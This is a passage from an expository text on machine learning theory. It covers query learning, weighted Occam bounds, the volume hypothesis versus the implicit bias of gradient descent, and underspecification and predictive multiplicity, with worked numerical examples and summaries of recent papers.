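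| Linear boundaries in a plane | 1/ε | 1/ε | ln(1/ε) |

To see why linear boundaries change columns, suppose the pool contains 1,000 inputs spaced evenly around a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a learner restricted to the pool may have to check nearly all 1,000. But very far from the circle, about half of all directions lie on each side of the line. A learner that may query anywhere in the plane can therefore find which way the line faces by binary search on distant points. About ten labels determine the direction to within the spacing of the inputs, and a few more, on the inputs nearest that direction, identify the one the line cuts off.

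Wang and Dughmi's proof for the plane works for any pool and uses convexity. If several points have the same label, so does every point in their convex hull. A constant number of well-chosen queries therefore determines the labels of a constant fraction of the pool, and the learner repeats this on the rest. Earlier, more complicated methods achieved a logarithmic number of queries in any number of dimensions.

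The star number is infinite for both intervals and linear boundaries, so it can't explain why invented inputs help with only one of them. Wang and Dughmi first tried replacing it with the number of invented inputs a teacher would need to settle the labels of any sample. This number is bounded for linear boundaries, where invented inputs help, and unbounded for intervals, where they don't. But they also constructed a class from functions with four linear pieces where two inputs are always enough for the teacher, yet every learner needs a number of queries that grows as a power of 1/ε, because the learner has to find those inputs itself.

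They conjecture that a logarithmic number of queries is enough exactly when a constant number of queries can always halve the possible labellings of a sample. This condition is sufficient, but nobody knows whether it is necessary for infinite classes. It is not necessary for finite classes. Wang and Dughmi describe classes where the first queries identify the group containing the ground truth and later queries identify the ground truth within that group. In one such class of about 21 million hypotheses, 40 queries are always enough to identify the ground truth, although halving the class at the start takes at least ten.

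A person may be unable to label inputs that the learner invents. This is a problem for photographs or speech, but much less so for a task such as comparing two numbers, where every string has a correct answer.

Noise also makes distant points less useful to query. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear boundaries when the inputs are normally distributed and there may be no boundary that fits every label. Distant points almost never occur naturally, so their labels could all be wrong and add almost nothing to the best boundary's error. The learner must therefore find an example of the rarer label among ordinary inputs. If that label has probability p, this takes about 1/p queries, or 1/ε if that is smaller. The number of further queries grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and with powers of ln(1/ε).

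### When a pool can replace invented inputs

A large enough pool may contain an input close to any that the learner would have invented. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when a close match is good enough for linear boundaries through the origin with noise-free labels. For these boundaries, an input's label depends only on its direction, and the opposite direction has the opposite label. The learner can wait for a natural input that points almost the same way as the invented one and use its label, or wait for one that points almost the opposite way and reverse its label.

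Sharma proves that this works under two conditions. Every hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) must have probability zero, and every range of directions, taken together with its mirror image, must have positive probability. The first condition ensures that few inputs lie so close to the boundary that a slightly different direction would change their label. The second ensures that a suitable substitute eventually turns up. In k dimensions, the learner then needs on the order of k (ln k)³ ln(k/(εδ)) labels for any such distribution. If either condition is dropped, there are distributions for which a learner choosing from a pool, even an unlimited one, needs about 1/ε labels, while a learner that invents inputs needs only about ln(1/ε).

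This is consistent with Hanneke and Yang's result, because their worst-case distributions can place all the inputs on a few points, as in the circle example. Sharma extends the guarantee to boundaries that don't pass through the origin, if the inputs can fall anywhere in the space and every hyperplane has probability zero, as is true of normal distributions.

The saving in labels can require an enormous number of unlabelled inputs. Sharma proves that in three or more dimensions, for any limit on unlabelled inputs fixed in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions forces the learner to request about 1/ε labels. Sharma also cites a lower bound for normal distributions when the boundary need not pass through the origin. Under this bound, a learner that keeps its labels near the logarithmic rate must inspect a number of inputs that grows roughly as e^(1/ε). At a tolerance of 1 per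 cent, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is more than 10^43 inputs.

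## Favouring some perfect fits over others

Well-chosen inputs remove wrong hypotheses faster, but a learner with a limited number of labels will usually still have several perfect fits left and must choose one. It could have excluded some in advance by using a smaller class. A less restrictive option is to keep every hypothesis, rank them before seeing any labels, and output the highest-ranked one that fits.

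### A bound with unequal weights

The counting bound for a finite class treats all hypotheses alike. Suppose the learner instead gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The earlier proof needs only a small change:

1. Give each hypothesis its own limit on error, (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n.
2. If the error of h is above its limit, the probability that h fits all n labels is at most e raised to the power −n times that limit, which works out as P(h) × δ.
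3. Add this up over all hypotheses. The probability that any of them fits perfectly while exceeding its limit is at most δ, because the weights add up to at most 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every perfect fit h has an error of at most (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. Equal weights, P(h) = 1/|H|, give the counting bound.

One way to choose the weights is to write each rule as a string of bits, in a code where no description is the beginning of another. A rule of L bits gets weight 2^(−L), and these weights add up to at most 1. For an error of 1 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent, a 30-bit rule that fits needs about 2,400 labels and a 1,000-bit rule about 70,000, with each extra bit adding about 69.

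Weights also let a learner favour a small class without ruling out other functions. Restricting the class to conjunctions on 20 bits reduced the sufficient number of labels from 72 million to about 2,500, but it left the learner with no right answer if the truth was not a conjunction. The learner can instead spread half of the total weight equally over the conjunctions and the other half equally over all Boolean functions, then output the heaviest perfect fit. The sufficient number of labels is then only 69 more than with the restricted class if the truth is a conjunction, and at most 69 more than with the unrestricted class if it isn't.

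The hypothesis class can even be infinite. If every computer program gets a weight based on its length, the number of labels needed depends on the length of the shortest program for the ground truth. No single number of labels is enough for all programs, much as in identification in the limit.

### Does the bound favour simple rules?

Like the counting bound, this result is often called Occam's razor, but its proof doesn't rely on simplicity. It only requires the learner to fix the weights before seeing the labels, so the same guarantee would hold even if the most convoluted rules had the shortest codes.

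*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) traces this objection to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who noted in 1978 that simplicity was only incidental to such arguments, since any equally small set of hypotheses would have worked as well. Daniel Herrmann sharpened the point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses among small sets of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

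The length of a description also depends on the language. In the four-bit example, the reversed rule matches the first bit on the ten labelled inputs and contradicts it on the other six. Describing this rule takes a long sentence in English, but another language could have a single word for it. A learner would break the condition on the weights if it coined that word after seeing the ten examples, but not if it already had the word.

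A perverse ranking does weaken the bound for the ground truth. If the ground truth has a 1,000-bit description when it could have had a 30-bit one, the bound requires 70,000 labels instead of 2,400. The weights are therefore a guess about which rules are likely to be true. Some guess is unavoidable in an infinite class, since at most 2^30 rules can have a weight of 2^(−30) or more, but this limit doesn't determine which rules those should be.

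Sterkenburg offers a qualified defence of simplicity in hypothesis classes, not in individual hypotheses. A class is simple if it has a low VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how the rules are written down. A class with few adjustable numbers can still have a high VC dimension. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but the class has infinite VC dimension. The defence is a means-ends argument that if we want a guarantee of learning relative to our assumptions, we have to express them as a class of finite VC dimension, and the smaller the dimension, the better the guarantee. Prior knowledge limits how simple we can make the class, since one that is too simple may exclude every accurate rule.

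This argument seems right, and it gives us a reason to commit to narrow assumptions when we have grounds for them. But it gives no reason to think that the simpler of two perfect fits is more likely to be true, as the usual slogan suggests. The weighted bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the labels, so it doesn't limit error in regions where no data fall.

### Drawing the parameters at random

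Neural networks come with weights P(h) that nobody chose deliberately. If we draw all of a network's parameters at random, some functions come up far more often than others. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by a and then by b, where a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine settings, five output 0 for every input, two return the input unchanged and two reverse its sign. With a third such multiplier, 19 of the 27 settings output 0 for every input.

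*Guess and check* is a learner that relies on nothing else. It draws parameters at random until it finds a setting with zero loss, and outputs that. Let p be the probability that a single draw computes the ground truth. The number of labels guess and check needs depends on p:

1. A function with an error above ε fits n random labels with probability at most e^(−εn). On average, then, the bad functions that still fit have a total weight of at most e^(−εn).
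2. The ground truth always fits, so the perfect fits together have a weight of at least p.
3. Guess and check outputs each perfect fit with a probability proportional to its weight. The probability that it outputs a bad one is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p.

This is at most δ once n reaches (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε, the same formula as before, with p as the weight of the truth. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a bound of this form with slightly larger constants and also explain it another way. Guess and check needs about 1/p draws, on average, to hit the truth. In effect, it picks from a list of about 1/p functions that it could have drawn before seeing the data, so ln(1/p) takes the place of ln|H|.

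So a large network can need few labels if p is not too small. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units and one output, and each of its 10,100 weights can be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose also that a network with only two hidden units could compute the ground truth. The large network computes the same function if two of its hidden units copy the small network's 202 weights and the other 98 have an outgoing weight of 0. The remaining 9,800 weights can be anything. Only 300 weights have to take particular values, so p is at least 3^(−300), and about 33,000 labels are enough for an error of 1 per cent. A bound that counts every setting of the large network gives 1.1 million labels. Someone who knew that two hidden units were enough, and searched only networks of that size, would need about 22,500.

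Guess and check reduces the number of labels needed but not the computing time, since it might take about 10^143 draws here. Buzaglo and colleagues study it to isolate what the architecture alone contributes. In deeper networks more weights have to be right, because the spare units in one layer must not affect the copied units in the next. Giving every unit a scaling factor reduces the number of weights that have to be right, since setting that one factor to zero switches a spare unit off.

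With continuous weights, the probability of copying a small network exactly is zero, so *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) counts approximate copies instead. Each copied weight can vary within a short interval, and the spare units have such negative offsets that they always output 0, which leaves most of the other weights free. If a network of width w and depth d can approximate the truth, then a random perfect fit of width W and depth D has an error of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms, where a prediction counts as wrong if it misses by more than a set tolerance. The large network has roughly W²D parameters, so this improves on an error proportional to the parameter count when wd is much smaller than W.

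The method also covers wrong labels, which a perfect fit has to reproduce. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, one at each wrong label, and treats the result as a slightly larger small network. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound on the error stops falling at around W times that share, where W is the network's width. With 1 per cent of labels wrong and a width of 100, that product is 1, so the guarantee is useful only for narrow networks or very clean data.

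### When each label removes a dimension

All these guarantees allow some error. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that in some cases a random perfect fit is exactly right after a finite number of labels. An *interpolator* is a parameter setting with zero training loss, and the *true set* consists of the settings that compute the ground truth on every input. If the network has d parameters and the true set has dimension t, then d − t + 1 real-valued labels are enough for almost every interpolator to lie in the true set.

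For example, a small network that computes w₂(w₁x + b₁) + b₂ matches the ground truth 2x + 1 exactly when w₁w₂ = 2 and w₂b₁ + b₂ = 1. These two conditions on four parameters make the true set, the settings that compute the ground truth, a two-dimensional surface. One labelled example, such as x = 1 with label 3, imposes only one condition and leaves a three-dimensional set of interpolators. Nearly all of them are wrong, because a surface has no volume in three dimensions. Adding a second example, x = 2 with label 5, leaves only the true set.

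The theorem gives 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 labels here, one more than necessary, but some other cases need the extra label. Suppose the model computes ax + a²x², with one parameter a, whose true value is 1. Both a = 1 and a = −2 fit the example x = 1 with label 2, so a second example is needed to rule out a = −2.

The proof follows the dimension of the wrong interpolators as labels arrive:

1. Each labelled example is an equation that the parameters must satisfy. The interpolators form a set that splits into finitely many basic pieces.
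2. Take a piece that isn't contained in the true set. It includes a setting that computes a wrong function. The difference between that function and the truth is *analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that isn't 0 everywhere is 0 only on a set of inputs with probability zero.
3. The next random input therefore exposes that setting with probability one, and the piece loses at least one point. A basic piece of this kind can't lose a point without losing a whole dimension.
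4. After n labels, the wrong interpolators have dimension at most d − n. The true set satisfies every equation, so it keeps its dimension t.
5. Once n reaches d − t + 1, the wrong interpolators have a lower dimension than the true set. A random draw from all the interpolators then misses them with probability one, just as a dart thrown at a board misses any given line.

How useful this is depends on t. If only one setting is right, t is 0 and the learner needs up to d + 1 labels, which is a lot for a large network. Larger networks usually have many redundant settings, which raises t. Yoshida and colleagues bound t from below for networks with analytic activations, again by having the large network reproduce a smaller one. For example, with ten inputs and a true network of three hidden units, a trained network of 100 hidden units has 1,201 parameters, but 135 labels are enough. If both networks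 have two hidden layers of these sizes, the trained network has 11,301 parameters, and 438 labels are enough.

For *deep linear networks*, which stack layers without any activation between them, the paper states that one more label than the number of parameters in the true network is enough, whatever the size of the trained network. With ten inputs, one output and a true network of a single layer, that is 12 labels. The published proof has a gap, because it uses the final bias, which is constant, to cancel the effect of the spare units, which changes with the input. The bound still holds by a simpler argument. A deep linear network of any depth computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and with ten inputs, 11 examples in general position determine that function. Every perfect fit is then right, so we learn little about random draws from this case.

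Yoshida and colleagues tested the theorem on deep linear networks of two, four and six layers. For each number of labels, they used guess and check to collect 1,000 networks with a training loss below 0.01. The test loss had become small by the predicted number of labels.

They also trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Guess and check was too slow, so they used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, to produce 2,000 networks for each subset size. To estimate the dimension of the true set, they trained another 30,000 networks on all of MNIST. The test loss was again low by the time the subsets reached the predicted number of labels. This is much weaker evidence, since Adam may favour some perfect fits over others, and networks that fit all of MNIST need not compute the true rule. Another search method, which doesn't follow gradients,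 gave largely similar results.

### Why yes-or-no labels are so much more expensive

Exact identification from a few hundred labels is consistent with György and colleagues' lower bound of 524,288 random examples for telling apart two rules that compare 20-bit numbers. That bound is large because the two rules disagree only on ties, which are rare in random examples. Two different analytic functions give different real-valued outputs on almost every input, so their disagreement probability is 1. A single label therefore tells them apart, and the lower bound is trivial in their case.

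A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. It typically rules out part of parameter space and leaves a region of full dimension, whereas a real-valued label with unlimited precision imposes an exact equation. If each label gave the difference between the two 20-bit numbers, instead of only whether that difference was at least 0, 41 suitably independent examples would determine all 40 weights and the constant. Rounding the labels would bring back some of the difficulty, because similar functions would again agree on most inputs.

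The dimension-counting theorem therefore needs strong assumptions. The labels must contain no noise, since a network that fits a wrong label perfectly can't match the true function. The network must be able to compute the true function. The inputs must come from a continuous distribution, which rules out strings of bits. And the activations must be analytic, like tanh and the sigmoid. The popular ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0, isn't analytic, and a ReLU network can differ from the true function in one small region and match it exactly everywhere else.

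No real training run reaches a loss of exactly zero either. Yoshida and colleagues show that a random setting within a small distance r of an interpolator has an error of order r², except with a probability proportional to r. They don't say how large the constant in that probability is, so the result doesn't show how close to zero a given network's loss has to get.

### The same architecture contains good and bad fits

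Bad perfect fits exist, even if they are so rare in parameter space that a random perfect fit is likely to be good. Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Global Minima of DNNs*, show how to build both kinds in the same ReLU network. They divide the input space into small cubes and average the labels in each. The good network predicts roughly this average, except for a tiny spike at each training input, where it matches the label exactly. The bad network predicts the opposite of the average except at its spikes, like the reversed classifier described earlier. Both have zero training loss on every dataset without contradictory labels.

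As the data grow and the cubes shrink at a suitable rate, the good network approaches the lowest possible error, and in classification the bad network approaches the highest. For n examples with d inputs, two hidden layers of 4dn and 2n units are enough. With 1,000 examples and ten inputs, that means 40,000 and 2,000 units. Bad fits aren't hard to find, since the computing time for either network grows only as d²n².

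Something must therefore steer real training towards good fits, and gradient descent is an obvious candidate. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only example is the input (1, 2) with label 5. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is a perfect fit. The gradient of the squared loss is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves in that direction and stops at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, the perfect fit closest to the starting point. The loss is the same for every perfect fit, so the preference for the closest one comes from the training procedure. Such a preference is called *implicit bias*.

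Which perfect fit a training procedure favours depends on the set-up. The same procedure ends at a different fit if it starts from a different point. For linear classifiers, it favours the fit with the maximum margin. When the model multiplies parameter matrices together, starting from very small values favours products of low rank, whose rows are all linear combinations of a few rows.

### Is it the optimiser or the architecture?

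The *volume hypothesis* holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that predict well take up far more space than those that don't. Almost any search would then find one that predicts well, so gradient descent's bias towards particular settings would be secondary. The results on guess and check show that this can be true, but early experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether it explains ordinary training.

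Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess and check predicted about as well as gradient descent. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found in 2024 that it did worse, and attributed the earlier result to the choice of initial weights and the scaling of the loss. But they used at most 32 training examples, because guessing becomes too slow with more. A 2026 study with much more data, which estimated volumes by a method from molecular physics, found that typical perfect fits were often as good as the results of gradient descent, or better. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces the disagreement to the amount of data.

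Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. They used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must avoid each combination to visit them all equally often shows how common that combination is. The longest runs took nearly four weeks. The table compares the most common test accuracy among perfect fits in their basic network with the test accuracy of gradient descent. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the error rate of the most common perfect fits divided by that of gradient descent.

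| Dataset | Training images | Typical perfect fit | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST (digits) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

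Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally diminishes with more data. The gap in percentage points does shrink, with some exceptions, but partly because both methods make fewer mistakes. On the digits, a typical perfect fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, and the ratio also rose between 30 and 600 images for the deeper and wider networks. The ratio fell only on the clothing images, so the data support a growing role for the architecture there, but not clearly on the digits.

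*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent matters in one case, when a network that multiplies several matrices together must recover a matrix from weighted sums of its entries. In the experiments, the true matrix was 5 × 5 with rank one, and the learner received 15 sums. As the network became wider, guess and check deteriorated until it did no better than a random network that ignored the data. Gradient descent from small initial values did well at every width with linear and tanh activations.

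This is because the entries of the product in a very wide random network behave like independent random numbers, so matching 15 of their combinations reveals nothing about the other ten. Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so deep random networks favour matrices like the true one here. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check becomes nearly perfect as depth grows, for linear networks with a suitable normalization and a true matrix of rank one. Depth would presumably not help if the true matrix had higher rank, since an architecture's bias, like Occam weights, helps only when it suits the problem.

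The failure of wide networks is compatible with the positive theorems. The bounds of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang grow with the width of the large network, so for a fixed amount of data they guarantee nothing once the network is wide enough. Counting dimensions leads to the same conclusion. A two-layer linear network of width k has 10k parameters in the 5 × 5 problem. For widths of 8 or more, the true set has dimension 10k − 25, while the set of parameter settings that fit 15 sums exactly has dimension 10k − 15. Almost every perfect fit is therefore wrong. The theorem of Yoshida and colleagues applies only with 26 or more sums.

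It seems most likely that the architecture and the optimiser both influence which perfect fit training finds, in proportions that depend on width, depth and the amount of data. Nobody has measured these proportions in a network close to the size of a modern language model, where drawing a perfect fit at random is infeasible.

### When more reasoning steps leave one perfect fit

The architecture can also favour some perfect fits over others by making some functions impossible to compute. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that apply the same step repeatedly before answering, as a language model does when it reasons at length. Only the final answer has a label. The step can be any function, but the model has to apply it k times.

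The smallest case has three inputs, A, B and C, and the true rule sends A to B, B to C and C to A. The learner sees the first two labels and has to work out where C goes. With a single step, all three answers are possible. With more steps, some of them are not:

| Steps (k) | Answers for C that a perfect fit can give |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B or C |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | A (the truth) |
| 5 | A or B |
| 6 | none |

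After a few repetitions, every starting point is in a loop, and two different points in a loop can never merge. This rules out the answer C, which would send both B and C to the same place. The answer B makes B and C swap places. An even number of steps can't produce a swap, because repeating any rule an even number of times on a loop of two returns both points to where they started. Similarly, a multiple of three steps can't produce the true loop of three.

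For a loop of n inputs with one label missing and k at least n − 1, the truth is possible if k and n have no common factor, and the only wrong competitor disappears if k and n − 1 have one. When n is 2,311, n − 1 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, so about 79 per cent of large values of k leave the truth as the only perfect fit. For those values, the learner can no longer express the wrong answer, even though the labels are the same.

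Longer reasoning is not always better in this example. Three steps leave only a wrong answer, and five leave more ambiguity than four. Four steps also work better here because the truth is a loop. If B and C swapped places instead, four steps would exclude the right rule. Xue and colleagues nevertheless found a similar pattern in trained models. When they trained transformers that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, accuracy on familiar problems levelled off after a few passes, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones kept rising as they trained with more passes. The same could happen when they trained language models on mathematics with a larger budget of reasoning tokens and then tested them on other topics.

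## Models with equal scores that behave differently

If two hypotheses fit the labels perfectly and have zero probability of disagreeing on inputs from the data distribution, more labels from the same source cannot separate them, as in the earlier example of two sensors that always match. The learner's inductive bias then has to determine which hypothesis it chooses.

Suppose the inputs are four-bit strings and the first bit is 1 in every training example, so only eight of the 16 possible strings appear in training. The *second-bit rule* gives the label 1 whenever the second bit is 1, while the *AND rule* also requires the first bit to be 1. The two rules agree on all eight training strings and differ only on the four strings that begin with 01.

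If H contains every Boolean function, 2^8 = 256 functions fit the labels. The PAC guarantees cover only the training distribution, so they hold for both rules. But if all 16 strings later become equally likely, a learner that picked the wrong rule will mislabel a quarter of its inputs.

### Which fit a network picks

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied which perfect fit a network learns when part of the input space never appears in training. They write each bit as 1 or −1, so every Boolean function becomes a weighted sum of products of bits. The *degree* of a function is the number of bits in its longest product. If labels are also written as 1 or −1, the second-bit rule is x₂, which has degree 1. The AND rule is (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1)/2, which has degree 2 but simplifies to x₂ when x₁ is always 1.

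The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the perfect fit that puts the least weight on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. Here it is x₂, so a network biased toward this interpolator will learn the second-bit rule whichever of the two rules is true.

Abbe and colleagues prove that random features models have this preference. In these networks the hidden units are random and fixed, and training changes only the output weights. The argument runs as follows:

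1. Gradient descent from zero ends at the perfect fit whose squared output weights have the smallest sum.
2. With d input bits, random units depend only weakly on products of many bits. To give a product of k bits the coefficient c, the squared output weights must add up to roughly c²d^k.
3. A product of two bits therefore costs about d times as much as a single bit. If either would fit the data, nearly all the weight goes to the single bit.

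If the penalties were exactly d and d², a network with 15 input bits would learn (15/16)x₂ + (1/16)x₁x₂. On a string that begins with 01, it would output 0.875 and so give the label 1, as the second-bit rule does. The theorem applies in the limit as the numbers of units and input bits grow, for a function that depends on only a few of the bits.

Transformers showed the same preference in experiments with 15 input bits. In one test the label was the product x₀x₁, and the two bits were never both −1 in training. The transformer learned something close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which outputs −3 for the missing pair instead of 1. Another of the paper's examples is a majority vote of three people in which the first two never both vote no in training. The minimum-degree interpolator gets the result wrong when those two vote no and the third votes yes. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) also uses this example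 as a test.

The missing region can cause large errors even when it is small. Suppose the label is the product of all 15 bits, and the training data contain every string with at most ten −1s, which is 94 per cent of all strings. By a theorem of Abbe and colleagues, the minimum-degree interpolator has a mean squared error above one million over all strings. They use this result to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones.

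Some networks follow the preference only partly or not at all. Multilayer perceptrons kept some weight on the longer products. A transformer with one-way attention and no explicit position information gave x₀x₁ 55 per cent of the weight when x₀ was always 1, but it gave the product hardly any weight for most other positions of the two bits. When one of four bits was always 1 in training, a standard transformer almost recovered the product of all four if the input contained only those bits, but not if the input was slightly longer. With a product of two bits, it followed the preference even on very short inputs. So it is unclear which rule a transformer would learn from the four-bit strings in the worked example.

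Later work has extended the theory and found more limits. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the analysis to non-Boolean functions. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on any variable that stayed constant in training, so it must fail if the ground truth depends on such a variable.

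*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights favour functions whose output rarely changes when a single bit flips. This bias predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn the rule that the label equals the first bit, yet trained transformers learn it at practical input lengths. The bias in random weights therefore doesn't reliably predict which functions training will find.

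In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a small transformer learned an XOR rule with 96.8 per cent accuracy, while methods that interpolate between known inputs scored zero. However, training ran the rule forward for four steps, so labels from later steps could provide indirect evidence about the unlabelled cases.

### Exact ties, underspecification and Rashomon sets

In most reported cases of models with equal scores, the scores are only approximately equal. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return models that score about equally on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. These models usually make some mistakes, and they may also disagree on inputs from the training distribution.

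Alexander D'Amour and colleagues made the term "underspecification" widely known in 2020. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, mostly changing only the random seed, which determines things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. The retrained models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests of specific abilities, such as recognizing blurred photographs.

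The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a class whose loss on the dataset is within a chosen margin of the lowest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) traces the name to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models in the set make different predictions for the same individual.

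Two rules can differ in loss and still both belong to the Rashomon set, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose the first bit is 0 in one training example in 10,000, and the second bit is 1 half the time. The second-bit rule and the AND rule now disagree on one example in 20,000, so about 60,000 labels are enough to tell them apart with 95 per cent probability. But their losses differ by only about 0.005 percentage points, so with a margin of one percentage point, both rules will normally stay in the Rashomon set however many labels are collected.

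### Would more labels from the same source help?

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared language models that differed only in their random seed. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. They measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed on 4,662 tokens of text.

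Until about training step 256, the models became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 while learning to use context, even though each was still getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had started.

More text could reduce these differences, because the models assign different probabilities to ordinary text and each next token is evidence about which model's probabilities are better. The larger models were still converging late in training, but the smallest may lack the capacity to converge with them. Even if the models agreed perfectly on ordinary text, they could still respond differently to inputs that such text never contains.

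In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) traced the disagreement between models to the optimiser. They trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility, a measure of price variation, for shares in the S&P 500 index. They combined four architectures with three optimisers, trained each combination with 13 seeds, and tested the models on 564,795 observations. The difference in average error was statistically significant for only seven of the 66 pairs of combinations.

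To rule out the effect of random starting weights, Cortesi and colleagues then trained models from the same weights, on data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser produced differences in predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as large as rerunning either optimiser did. The predictions differed by 5 to 16.7 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the size of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent. Portfolios chosen using the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns before costs, but the amount of trading varied by up to 58 per cent.

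More labels could show that neither model in such a pair is the best possible. If two forecasts have the same mean squared error and lie a root-mean-square distance D apart, averaging them lowers that error by D²/4. For the distances in this study, the improvement is roughly 0.06 to 0.7 per cent. A simple linear model designed for volatility also had a lower error than all 12 combinations, so none of the tied networks was the best available forecast.

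Singh and Castillo studied a harder case, because the labels are uncertain events in people's lives. Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether someone will return to prison for a new crime. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases to build scoring systems with whole-number weights, in which a worse value on any feature could never lower the estimated risk. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

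Two models picked at random agreed on 91 per cent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent. Most disagreements were over people near the threshold between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on agreement for any set of models with a given average error. At an error of 35 per cent, close to that of their basic scoring system, the limit for 78 models is about 54 per cent. Agreement was therefore far above the minimum, even though the models' weights varied widely. Singh and Castillo suggest that the restriction on weights and the similar group error rates may have increased agreement, but they did not compare the models with an unrestricted set.

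More labelled releases would help rank two of these models, but many would be needed. Suppose the models disagree on 9 per cent of people, and one is right in 52 per cent of those cases. Identifying the better model with 95 per cent probability would take about 19,000 labelled releases, more than the whole dataset contains. The better model would still be wrong about 48 per cent of the people on whom they disagree.

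Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43 per cent under the basic scoring system to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. The average accuracy over the two groups hardly changed. The policy gives each person the benefit of the doubt, which may be a good reason to adopt it, but it provides no evidence about which model is right.

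In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that European law requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for individual people as well as for whole datasets. They recommend training several comparable models and telling users when those models give conflicting predictions for a person.

Labels can also be used to reduce disagreement between models. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, repeatedly pick two models that disagree strongly, check which does worse on validation labels in the region where they disagree, and correct its predictions there. In their experiments, this often reduced disagreement almost to zero. If both models fit every validation label, however, they would not disagree on the validation set, and the method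 would have nothing to correct.

Their method can also include a step that changes labels the models' average prediction strongly contradicts. This makes sense if those labels are mistakes, but it could erase a true exception, such as one string that breaks an otherwise simple rule.

Choosing the seed that scores best on a second measure is also unreliable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an input would leave a model's answer unchanged. For models trained on handwritten digits, the seeds' scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6 per cent. For another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1 per cent, so a seed that scored well on one test set could have an average score on the other.

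### What can break an exact tie

To distinguish the second-bit rule from the AND rule, the learner needs information that the training source can't supply. The table shows how many of the 256 functions remain after adding different kinds of information.

| Added information | Functions left | Which of the two rules remain |
|---|---|---|
| More labels with the first bit at 1 | 256 | Both |
| The label of 0000 | 128 | Both |
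| The label of 0100 | 128 | One |
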